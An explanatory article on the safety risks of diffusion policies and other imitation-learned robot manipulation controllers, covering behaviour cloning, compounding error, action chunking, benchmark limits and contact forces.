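# Safety risks of diffusion policies and imitation-learned manipulation controllers

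## What are imitation-learned controllers and diffusion policies?

An imitation-learned controller is a program that moves a robot by imitating recorded human behaviour. A person first performs a task many times with the robot, usually by remote control, while a computer records the sensor measurements and the person's motion commands. Engineers then train a neural network on these recordings, called demonstrations, until it produces similar commands from similar measurements. The trained network is the robot's *policy*, the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write rules for gripping a cup or build a physical model of how a sleeve folds.

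A diffusion policy is an imitation-learned policy that generates motion much as image generators produce pictures. It starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a usable movement is left. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique to camera-guided robot arms. Flow matching, a closely related technique, now generates the motion in large robot models from companies such as Physical Intelligence and Nvidia.

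### One control cycle

Suppose a two-armed robot is clearing dishes from a table. At the start of each cycle, cameras capture images, typically one from each wrist and one from a position overlooking the scene, and encoders in the joints measure the angles of the arms. (Measurements of the robot's own body are called *proprioception*.) The policy takes in the images, the joint angles and, in larger models, a written instruction. It then predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands, all at once.

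*π0* (Black, Brown et al., 2024) reports timings for one such model. On a consumer graphics card, encoding three camera images took 14 milliseconds, processing the whole observation took another 32, and generating the motion took 27, for a total of 73. Each chunk holds 50 commands. A robot that takes 50 commands a second executes the first 25 in half a second. The policy then receives new images, and a new chunk replaces the unused half of the old one. Arms in the same study that take 20 commands a second execute 16 commands over 0.8 seconds. While either type of robot executes these commands, new images cannot alter its motion, which matters most when something nearby is moving.

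Each command is a target, such as a position for the gripper, rather than a motor current. A conventional low-level controller runs at a higher rate to move the arm there. In one experiment by Chi and colleagues, the policy issued 10 targets a second, and software filled in the points between them at 125 a second. The low-level controller may do nothing except follow targets. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the control system of π0's successor as very simple, with PD controllers that track the network's output without trajectory planning or collision detection. A PD controller pulls each joint harder the further it is from its target, and damps its speed. If a target is behind a glass, such a system sends the arm through the glass unless the network has learned to go around it.

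### Behaviour cloning and the trouble with averages

The simplest recipe for training is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning with the demonstrations as the answer key. Every recorded moment supplies a pair: *s*, what the robot sensed, and *a*, what the operator commanded. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its output π(s) lands close to *a*. In the basic version, which Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, write out, closeness means squared distance:

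L = E ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here E is the average over all pairs in the data. The robot does not practise during this training and receives no reward or penalty. The formula has no term for collisions or for whether the robot completes the task.

Squared error has a property that causes trouble for robots: the single prediction that minimises it is the mean of the recorded answers. Imagine an obstacle straight ahead that reaches 5 cm to either side of the arm's path. Half of the demonstrators swerved 10 cm to the left (−10) and half swerved 10 cm to the right (+10), from the same starting view. If the network outputs a swerve of *c*, its expected loss is

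½(c + 10)² + ½(c − 10)² = c² + 100

which is smallest at c = 0. The network has learned to drive into the obstacle, a thing no demonstrator did. An uneven split does not rescue it. With 70% of demonstrators going right, the mean is +4 cm, and the arm still hits.

Researchers had ways to deal with this problem before diffusion. A network can output a mixture of several bell curves instead of one number, or choose from a fixed list of motions. Chi and colleagues compared three such methods with their diffusion policy on a task called Push-T, in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked outline. From one starting position, the tool can pass the block on either side. Two of the older methods favored one side, and the third wavered between sides. The diffusion policy went left in some attempts and right in others, but stayed on one side within each attempt.

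Human data can cause problems other than averaging. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a plain behaviour-cloning network to put a square nut on a rod. The network succeeded in 79% of *rollouts* (complete attempts at the task) when trained on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but in only 53% when trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill. Its output was a mixture of five bell curves, which could represent alternative actions without averaging them, so the clumsier demonstrations probably account for a good part of the drop.

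The same study found that a low loss is a poor predictor of whether the robot will complete the task. The team set aside 30% of the nut-and-rod demonstrations and measured how well each saved copy of a network predicted them. The copies with the lowest error on this held-out data completed the task in 2.7% of rollouts on average, while the best copies from the same training runs completed it in 80.7%. Held-out error measures how well a network predicts the next command on a demonstrator's path. When the network runs the robot, small errors can grow as each one leads to a less familiar state.

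### How a diffusion policy generates motion

A diffusion policy trains its network to estimate noise. Training repeats the following many times. The computer draws a demonstrated chunk A⁰ from the data, together with the observation O that preceded it. It picks a step number *k* at random, between 1 and some maximum K such as 100, and generates random noise εᵏ of the strength assigned to that step. It adds the noise to the chunk. The network then receives the noisy chunk, the observation and the step number, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the mean squared error of that estimate:

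L = MSE( εᵏ , ε̂(O, A⁰ + εᵏ, k) )

At run time there is no demonstrated chunk to start from, so the policy draws one made entirely of noise, Aᴷ, and cleans it up in K rounds. Each round computes

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α( Aᵏ − γ ε̂(O, Aᵏ, k) + z )

where z is a little fresh noise, and a preset schedule fixes α, γ and the strength of z for every round. What remains after the last round is the chunk that the robot starts to execute. Chi and colleagues interpret each round as one step of noisy gradient descent: subtracting the estimated noise moves the chunk toward motions that the demonstrations make likely in this situation. The network encodes the camera images only once per chunk, however many rounds follow. With a sampling shortcut that trains on 100 noise levels but uses only 10 at run time, the team brought the delay down to a tenth of a second.

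This loss is also a squared error, so the policy still averages over the demonstrations, but only while the noise is high, when averaging is harmless. In the obstacle example, the demonstrated swerves are −10 and +10 cm. If the noisy value is +5 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 30 cm, it is almost impossible to tell which side the value came from, and the best estimate of the clean swerve is 0.6 cm, close to the middle. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 5 cm, the same value almost certainly came from the +10 cm group, and the best estimate is 9.6 cm. The early rounds therefore aim roughly at the middle, and the later ones settle on a side. That side depends on random numbers, so the same policy can move differently in the same scene, and a single successful run is limited evidence of how it will behave.

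Predicting a whole chunk of commands also helps with this. If the policy drew each command separately, one could belong to a left-hand path and the next to a right-hand path, and the arm would jitter between them. But the robot reacts late if it executes too many commands before predicting again. Chi and colleagues varied this number and found that eight worked best for most of their tasks.

"Diffusion Policy: Visuomotor Policy Learning via Action Diffusion" reports an average improvement in success of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. On a physical version of Push-T, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, against 20% and 0% for the best variants of two older methods. Both results measure task success, and the comparison did not score how gently the arm treated its surroundings.

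Flow matching also starts from random noise and refines it in steps, but the network learns a velocity, the direction straight from a noise sample to a demonstrated action chunk. At run time, the policy follows that velocity field in a few steps (π0 uses ten) without adding fresh noise.

### Vision-language-action models

The policies described so far mostly learn one task each, from a few hundred demonstrations. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a much larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the name to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a model that already handled text and pictures and trained it to output robot actions directly. When asked to move a can of Coca-Cola to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it toward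 a photograph of her, even though she appeared nowhere in its robot data.

π0 joins such a model to the kind of action generator described above. Its larger part, with 3 billion parameters, is a vision-language model that Google released under the name PaliGemma. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the *action expert*, draws on the larger part's processing of the images and the instruction and produces chunks by flow matching. The training data included about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. π0.5 adds a stage in between: given "put away the dishes", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then generates a chunk for that subtask in ten denoising steps. Nvidia's model for humanoid robots has a similar division of labour. In *GR00T N1* (2025) a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate transformer network turns noise into action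 chunks by flow matching. Its successor GR00T N1.5 keeps that design, as *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes.

Single-task diffusion policies and vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ in size, but their similarities matter more for safety. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) uses one formulation for both, in which the policy samples a chunk of H commands, executes the first h of them, and then takes a new observation. A VLA's ability to process language does not remove hazards that come from this loop or from copying demonstrations.

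Companies have begun to use these models outside the laboratory. A 2026 explainer on π0.5 in the newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs, and advises readers to be very skeptical of their demonstration videos. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that in San Francisco, Weave Robotics uses a Physical Intelligence model to fold clothes at a laundry, and a company called Ultra uses one to pack warehouse orders. Physical Intelligence's announcement *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with no operator inside. Most of the applications in that announcement ran the model on remote computers, and some had trouble with network connections.

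Homes are harder for robots to work in. Figure reported that in 30 homes new to its robots, they completed the whole task, such as folding towels or making a bed, in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%.

### The benchmarks behind most of the numbers

Trials on physical robots are slow, and a failed trial can break something. Much of the research on how these policies fail is therefore done in simulation, often using one of two sets of tasks.

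The first is robomimic, which Mandlekar and colleagues released with the study described above. Three of its tasks are relevant here. In Lift, an arm raises a small cube from a table. In Can, it moves a soda can from a large bin into a smaller one. Square, the nut-and-rod task, is the hardest of the three because the fit is tight. Each task comes with 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, and the image-based versions give the policy views from a front camera and a wrist camera, along with the gripper's position. The starting positions vary only slightly. In Lift, for example, the cube always starts in a small region at the centre of the table. Diffusion policies score close to the maximum under these conditions. Chi and colleagues' convolutional version, working from images, scored 100% on Lift, 97% on Can and 92% on Square, averaged over the last ten saved copies of each network.

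Many papers report only the score of a controller's best saved copy, not an average over several. On the Square task, with demonstrations from several operators, one of the older methods scored 64% with its best copy but averaged 38% over the last ten. Someone deploying a robot cannot run 50 trials on every copy to find the best one, so they should expect a success rate closer to 38%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the second benchmark, *LIBERO*, to study how robots learn one task after another, and VLA developers have since adopted it as a general test. It contains 130 household-style tasks with written instructions and 50 demonstrations each. Ten tasks vary only where objects are (LIBERO-Spatial), ten vary only which object to handle (LIBERO-Object), and ten vary only what to do with it (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining 100 mix all three kinds of variation, and the ten longest of those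 form LIBERO-Long.

Both benchmarks decide whether a rollout succeeded by checking the state of the simulated objects. In Lift, the cube must rise above a set height. In LIBERO, every task has a goal made of simple statements, such as On(A, B), In(A, B) or Open(X), and the simulation stops when all of them are true. For the instruction to open the top drawer and put the bowl in it, the drawer must be open and the bowl inside. An arm can pass this check even if it sweeps a bottle off the table on its way to the drawer or slams the bowl down hard enough to crack a real one. The *success rate*, the share of rollouts that pass the check, therefore doesn't show whether either event happened.

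### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability and safety need different kinds of evidence. Reliability is whether the robot completes its task, which a success rate measures for the conditions tested. Safety is whether the robot avoids harming anyone or anything, whether or not it finishes. A robot that freezes halfway through laying a table is unreliable but may be perfectly safe. If it lays the table but strikes someone's hand, the task still counts as a success.

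*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction, defining robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. The two can conflict, since a robot that stops whenever a person comes near will finish fewer tasks. Römer and colleagues note that diffusion policies are among the best methods for completing complex manipulation tasks but do not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

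Security concerns whether an adversary can cause the harm on purpose, for instance by adding a faint pattern to the camera images, as Kalra and colleagues did. Ordinary testing is a poor guide to this risk. A fault that occurs once in a million normal runs hardly affects the success rate, but an attacker who finds the input that triggers it can supply that input every time.

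## Why do small errors grow while the robot is running?

A policy's own small errors can make it fail, even without an attacker, a hardware fault or any change to the scene. Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and its first command is 2 mm too far to the left. The next camera image shows the gripper in a position that no demonstrator's gripper occupied. The network has less relevant training data for that position, so its next command is likely to be a little worse, and that command moves the gripper even farther from the demonstrated positions. This growth in error is called *compounding error*.

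Small errors grow because the network is trained under different conditions from those in which it is used. During behaviour cloning, its inputs come from a demonstrator's recording, so its predictions have no effect on the next input. When the network runs the robot, its own commands determine what the cameras capture next.

### One mistake can spoil the rest of a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

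J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost of a run by the policy and J(π*) is the same for the expert. One factor of T is there because the policy has T chances to make a mistake. The other is there because a single mistake can spoil every step that follows it. In ordinary image classification, where an error on one photograph leaves the next photograph unchanged, the extra cost would be only Tε.

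At 50 commands a second, a 10-second run contains 500 commands. If the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step, and each mistake affects only its own step, a run contains 0.5 spoiled steps on average. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, the average rises to about 107. For a run twice as long, it is about 368, more than three times as many. The bound allows up to 250 for the shorter run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of extra spoiled steps grows with the square of T.

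Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained policy then runs, makes mistakes, and reaches states that the demonstrations do not contain. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. These new state-action pairs join the earlier data, the network trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the training data come to cover the states the policy reaches.

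With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to roughly uTε, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the collected data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. But if the wrong action knocks a glass onto the floor, no expert can undo it, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

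DAgger was tested on two video games, where mistakes cause no physical harm. On a physical arm, someone has to run a half-trained policy and let it make errors for the expert to correct.

### A growth factor for continuous motion

The quadratic bound treats every action as either right or wrong. That suits a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot arm's commands are continuous numbers, and a network almost never outputs exactly the number the expert would have chosen. The bound therefore counts almost every step as an error, however small the difference. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a learning problem in which the error shrinks steadily with more data while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. For robot arms, it is therefore more useful to measure how large an error is and how fast it grows.

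A one-line model shows what matters. Let e(t) be the gripper's distance from where it should be after t steps, and suppose that each new command adds a fresh error of 1 mm:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 1 mm

The factor *a* determines what happens to the error that is already there. Starting from zero, the model gives these distances:

| Growth factor *a* | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
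|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 mm | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 98 mm | 1.16 m |

After 10 steps the three cases still look fairly similar. After 50, one gripper is a centimetre off and another has missed the table. (A real arm would reach a joint limit or hit something first.)

The factor *a* describes the robot together with the learned policy. If the gripper is 10 mm too far to the left, a policy that moves it 1 mm back toward the correct position has *a* = 0.9. One that ignores the offset has *a* = 1, and one that misreads the unfamiliar view and moves the gripper another 1 mm to the left has *a* = 1.1. These values differ only because of the policy, since the arm, motors and table are the same. A skilled operator of the same arm may correct every slip, but that tells an engineer little about *a* for the network. It depends on what the network does off the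 demonstrated path, and the demonstrations mostly show what to do on it.

When *a* is above 1, better training also helps less than one might expect. Halving the fresh error to 0.5 mm halves the final distance, but the gripper still reaches any given distance only about seven steps later, or 0.15 seconds for a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

### A stable robot and a stable expert are not enough

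Simchowitz and colleagues proved that *a* need not stay below 1, even if the robot tends to settle by itself and the expert corrects errors well. In the systems they considered, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is also easy to imitate, because its actions involve no randomness and vary smoothly with the robot's state.

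Even so, the team constructed a family of such problems with an unpleasant property. A learner can match the expert to within a small error ε on the expert's own states. But whatever smooth, deterministic policy it learns, on at least one problem in the family the error during a run of H steps is at least in the order of

1.05ᴴ · ε

up to a fixed ceiling. The multiplier is about 11 after 50 steps and more than 17,000 after 200. Changing the training method does not help as long as the method uses only the demonstrations, and neither does adding the same random noise to the policy's output in every state.

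The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, which one can picture as forward and sideways. The demonstrations that could distinguish the systems all stay on the forward line, where both systems and both experts behave identically. Now suppose that a small error elsewhere has pushed the learner off the line, and that it responds with a sideways correction of *g* times the offset. For one choice of the construction's constants, each step multiplies the offset by

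1.5 + g in the first system, and g − 0.875 in the second.

The offset shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so *g* must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no single *g* shrinks the offset in both systems. The first expert uses −1.5, which removes the offset in one step in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. Even the best compromise value of *g* makes the offset grow by 19% per step in both.

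Both systems damp errors when left alone, so doing nothing would have been safe. But on the forward line, forward position tends to cause sideways motion, and both experts act to cancel this effect and stay on course. In the first system, the same effect helps damp sideways errors. A learner that copies the demonstrations faithfully also cancels the effect and loses the damping.

The result covers policies that are smooth, have no memory, and are either deterministic or equally noisy everywhere. The construction fails if any of these restrictions is dropped. Suppose for simplicity that the learner does not know whether to correct an offset by pushing left or right. A policy with memory can push one way and then the other, which removes the offset within a few steps whichever direction is correct. A random policy can pick a direction at random at each step, with an even chance of removing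 the offset completely each time, though a run of wrong choices makes the offset large. A non-smooth policy can choose the direction based on the size of the offset, so that a wrong push enlarges the offset into a range where the next push goes the other way.

Changing the data also works. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough in every direction around the path, plain behaviour cloning is enough, and its error grows only in proportion to the length of the run. All of this changes if the robot's own dynamics are unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that, for some such systems, the error can double at every step for any policy that learns from expert demonstrations alone.

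A diffusion policy's randomness depends on the state, and executing actions in chunks gives a policy a crude form of memory, so both methods might avoid the problem. In simulations of the construction, plain behaviour cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and one that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still. However, random commands beat every learned policy. The plain network's held-out loss also fell during training while its error in use rose, the same mismatch that Mandlekar and colleagues found on the nut-and-rod task. The team designed these problems to be hard, and it would take experiments to find out whether a task like folding a towel resembles them.

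### Two remedies, and what they assume

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The main condition is that if two copies of the robot start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands, with no corrections from the policy, the gap between them must eventually shrink exponentially.

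While the robot executes a chunk of commands, the policy cannot react to an error and so cannot amplify it, which gives the robot's own damping time to shrink the error. As a rough illustration, suppose that each new prediction doubles the error and damping then shrinks it by 10% per step. A chunk needs at least seven commands to keep the error from growing, because 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. If the robot does not damp errors, no chunk is long enough, and if its dynamics amplify them, longer chunks make the errors grow more.

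When the condition holds, the total error is at most a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. This guarantee requires the robot to execute the whole chunk of predicted commands, rather than only the first. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some model of the robot, which need not be accurate. Ordinary training does not enforce this stability.

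Small errors should shrink in a robot arm whose commands are target positions. Two arms that start 5 mm apart and receive the same target end up in nearly the same place, because the low-level controller pulls both toward it. In robomimic's tool-hanging task, which uses such a controller, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely reduced performance.

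The second remedy changes the demonstrations. A computer adds a small random disturbance to some of the expert's commands before the robot executes them, but records the commands the expert intended. The robot drifts slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. The network trains on a mixture of disturbed and clean demonstrations. This method requires smooth dynamics and policies and an expert who damps errors, but the robot doesn't have to damp them by itself. Under these conditions, the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

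On HalfCheetah, adding noise to the expert's commands worked about as well as DAgger, without running a half-trained policy to collect the data. Recording the disturbed command instead of the intended one ruined the result. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. For example, it could make a gripper spill a full glass.

### Do manipulation tasks damp errors by themselves?

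The guarantee for chunking depends on damping that was assumed but not measured. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) reports damping measurements from about 660,000 states in twelve simulated tasks, with more than half of the states coming from a single coffee-machine task. Four tasks came from the robomimic benchmark and eight from the MimicGen and RoboCasa benchmarks. Diffusion policies controlled the robot in six tasks and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 in four. The other two had demonstrations but no trained policy.

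At each state, the simulator first replayed a sequence of actions unchanged, then replayed it several more times with a random error in the first action's translation (its change of position). The error matched the policy's typical prediction error in size or, for the two tasks without a policy, a substitute value from another task. Goyal tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, usually for 24 steps, and fitted an exponential growth rate to it. A state counted as stable if the fitted rate implied that the gap at least halved over this period, and as unstable if it implied that the gap at least doubled. Both labels also required the rate to be clearly different from zero given the variation between runs. All other states counted as unresolved.

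The table gives the results for four of the tasks, at states from the demonstrations. The last column gives the results of the same test for the first eight steps only.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Tool hanging | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
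| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 74.4% |

Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states in any task were stable, and between 3% and 31% were unstable. Most states were unresolved, usually because the gap changed too little rather than because the measurement was too noisy. In the median state, the fitted rates imply that the gap grew by 15% to 87% over 24 steps, depending on the task. In the simple model above, this corresponds to a growth factor of about 1.006 to 1.026 per step while the policy is not reacting.

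The jump in the last column shows that an error typically grows quickly in the first few steps and then levels off. The results are therefore less alarming than they look from the eight-step figures, but they still do not support the assumption. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues allows an initial rise as long as the gap shrinks afterwards, whereas Goyal mostly found a plateau. This test would not detect damping that begins after step 24, but such damping would come too late for most chunks.

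The type of command may explain part of the disagreement. If a command means "go to this point", one wrong command does little lasting harm, because the next one brings the arm back on course. If it means "move 2 mm to the left", one wrong command leaves an offset that persists through later commands, which would produce this rise and plateau. Goyal breaks the results down by task and by the source of the states, but not by type of command, so this explanation remains untested.

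In a second test, the policy used up-to-date images to make a new prediction at every step after the error. This often stopped the error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Only between 3 and 88 states per task counted as stable, out of hundreds or thousands. Almost no states had errors that grew during replay but shrank under constant replanning. The diffusion policies had trained on ordinary demonstrations, with no examples of recovery, and they behaved as expected from the theory.

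These experiments were all run in simulation, and each injects only one error, whereas a running policy makes a new one with every prediction. They measure how far two runs drift apart, not whether the robot fails, and a gripper that is 5 mm off may still lift a cube. Goyal also trained a network to recognise unstable states from camera images and proprioception, with results ranging from weak to very good. Such a network could help a program that monitors the robot for failures at run time.

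### What is left of the case for chunking

There is strong evidence that chunking improves success, whatever the reason. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on LIBERO and robomimic. On LIBERO's ten longest tasks, policies that predicted and executed one action at a time succeeded in 20% of rollouts, while policies that executed chunks succeeded in 89%. On robomimic's tool-hanging task, the success rates were 28% and 75%.

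Results from the same study cast doubt on the usual explanations. The team built policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. On LIBERO's 90 shorter tasks, these delayed policies succeeded in 94% of rollouts, compared with 89% for chunks and 69% for single actions. So, at least on these tasks, a policy can get the benefit of chunking without committing to a sequence of actions.

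Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old images might help. First, people pause during demonstrations. When opening a drawer, a demonstrator stopped for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, while one that receives an image from before the pause can learn when to move on. Second, an older image comes from a time when less compounding error had built up.

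They also proved that delays and chunks reduce worst-case error growth by the same amount. For a chunk or delay of k steps, the bound falls from the order of 2ᴴ to (k+1)^(H/k). With H = 50 and k = 10, it drops from about 10¹⁵ to 161,051, which is still too large to usefully limit where the gripper could be. This proof, too, assumes that the robot's own dynamics do not enlarge a gap, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that Goyal measured.

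Delay accounts for only part of the effect, however. In tool hanging, delayed policies succeeded in only 52% of attempts, compared with 75% for chunked policies. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised success to 72%. The proposed explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments, and so behaves like a group of predictors whose individual errors partly cancel. On a physical arm, in three tasks with 50 attempts per method, policies with random delays matched or outperformed chunked policies. At 50 to 60 commands a second, a rate that some π0 robots use, delayed policies performed worse than chunked ones, and executing short sequences of actions did matter.

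Lazzati and colleagues also saw little sign that their policies chose between distinctly different actions in the same situation. If that is typical, the ability of randomized policies to avoid the limits in the theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues probably does not explain much of the success of diffusion policies in practice.

Chunking is therefore still a sensible way to help a robot finish more tasks, but engineers cannot rely on it to limit how far the arm drifts. Using a delay instead of chunks does not avoid slow reactions, because at 20 commands a second, a policy with a ten-step delay acts on images that are half a second old. A better-supported remedy for drift is to include recoveries in the training data, either through corrections, as in DAgger, or through disturbed demonstrations. In theory, both methods require an expert who can recover from errors, but neither relies on the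 arm to damp those errors by itself.

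## Why does copying safe demonstrations not make a robot safe?

Even a policy that never drifted, and stayed within a centimetre of what its operator would have done at every step, could still hurt someone. Its demonstrations show what a careful operator did, but not why. When the operator steers wide of a colleague's hand, the computer records images and a curved path. Nothing in the recording distinguishes that curve from one the operator made out of habit, so the network may learn to associate it with the hand, the tablecloth, or nothing in particular.

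### A training loss with no term for harm

In the behaviour-cloning formula, a prediction that is 1 cm off adds 1 cm² to the loss, whether the gripper is in free air or beside someone's fingers, and whether the error takes it toward the fingers or away from them. The losses for diffusion and flow matching have no term for harm either.

Dangerous moments also make up very little of the data. Two hundred 10-second demonstrations, recorded 20 times a second, contain 40,000 moments. If a hand is near the gripper in 40 of them, those moments get a thousandth of the weight in the average loss. Squared error that was ten times higher in those moments than elsewhere would raise the loss by less than 1%.

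Weighting errors at dangerous moments much more heavily in training would only make the network copy the operator more exactly in situations the operator faced. It would not show the network what to do when a child's hand appears where no demonstrator encountered one. Someone would also have to label the dangerous moments first, because ordinary recordings of images and commands don't mark them.

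Near-accidents and recoveries from them are rare in demonstrations because good operators avoid near-accidents. DAgger and disturbed demonstrations show that corrective data help with drift, but it would be too dangerous to swing an arm at someone's face several hundred times to record how an expert stops it. Operators also cause damage without noticing. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated household robots, shows a wine bottle falling behind the furniture, outside the operator's camera view. A recording like that can pass for a good demonstration if the task succeeded.

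### Moving without looking

Some of π0's arms move for 0.8 seconds between one set of camera images and the next. A person walking briskly, at 1.6 m/s, covers 1.28 m in that time, so someone who was more than a metre away in the last images may be touching the arm before the policy receives new ones.

| Robot | Commands executed per chunk | Time without new images | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|---|
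| π0, arms taking 20 commands a second | 16 | 0.8 s | 1.28 m |
| π0, arms taking 50 commands a second | 25 | 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| Physical arm used by Römer and colleagues | 6 | 0.2 s | 0.32 m |

These distances don't include computing time. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute, so the arm finishes a 0.8-second chunk nearly 0.9 seconds after the image the chunk was based on, and by then the person has moved about 1.4 m.

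Shorter chunks shrink these distances, but cutting them to single commands sharply reduced success in experiments by Lazzati and colleagues. Real-time chunking, a method from Physical Intelligence, generates the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one, so the arm no longer has to pause while the network computes. The method keeps fixed the commands that the arm will execute before the new chunk is ready and fills in the rest to follow on smoothly, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. But the fixed commands are still based on an old image, so they do not change if a person steps in before the new chunk is ready.

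A separate program with its own sensors can stop the arm in the middle of a chunk of actions, which the policy cannot do however well it was trained.

### Switching sides between chunks

Because each chunk starts from fresh random numbers, two consecutive chunks can follow different plans. In the earlier obstacle example, the first chunk may start to the left. If the arm has moved only a little by the policy's next observation, both routes are still plausible, and the next chunk may go right. The arm then crosses the middle, where it can hit the obstacle, just as it did when the policy averaged the two routes.

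The switch can also jerk the arm. Say the arm is 3 cm left of the centre line and the first target in the new chunk is 3 cm right of it. At 20 commands a second, the arm has 50 milliseconds to travel 6 cm, which requires an average speed of 1.2 m/s. A controller that limits speed or torque will soften the jerk, but the arm still follows a path from neither plan.

How often a policy switches sides between chunks is less clear. If each new chunk picked a side by an even coin toss, three chunks in a row would include at least one switch in 75% of attempts. Real policies should switch much less often, because the images soon show the arm on one side, and the demonstrations from there continue on that side. The Push-T results and those of Lazzati and colleagues also suggest that switching is uncommon on the standard benchmarks. It is a greater concern for a large model trained on demonstrations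 from many operators, who may have responded to the same view with several different motions.

Bidirectional decoding reduces switching between plans at run time. The policy samples several candidate chunks, and a selection rule favours those that agree with the plan already under way. The rule also compares the candidates with samples from a stronger and a weaker version of the policy, and prefers those closer to the stronger version's. Real-time chunking reduces switching too, because each new chunk has to continue from the old one. Both methods favour the old plan, which is a drawback for safety. If a hand has just entered the left-hand route, the robot may need to change its plan suddenly.

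### Turning position errors into force

To a first approximation, the low-level controller that pulls the arm toward each target behaves like a spring:

F = k · d

Here *d* is the distance between the commanded position and the position the arm has reached, and *k* is the controller's stiffness. In free air, *d* stays small because the arm can move to the commanded position. If a tabletop or a person's wrist blocks the arm, *d* remains and the arm pushes against the obstacle. With a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and a commanded position 3 cm beyond the surface, the force is 150 N, roughly the weight of a 15 kg mass. At 5 cm, it is 250 N. These are steady forces, and a moving arm adds an impact when it first makes contact.

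A policy can press too hard even if it copies its demonstrations exactly. To wipe a table, an operator commands positions slightly below the surface so that the sponge presses down. If the table at the customer's home is 1 cm higher and the policy outputs the same positions, the arm presses with an extra 50 N. Under the training loss, these positions are still a perfect prediction. Cameras may not help much, because a hard surface looks almost the same under 20 N as under 70 N.

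The simplest remedy is a softer controller. At 500 N/m, the 3 cm error produces only 15 N. However, the arm follows its targets less accurately, and a 2 kg object that the controller does not account for makes it sag by about 4 cm instead of 4 mm. Force-aware policies are designed to avoid this trade-off. Some also take readings from a force sensor, and others output a stiffness along with each target, so the arm can be stiff when it carries a pan and soft when it wipes a plate. But policies trained by imitation copy the forces in the demonstrations, and their loss still does not penalize harm.

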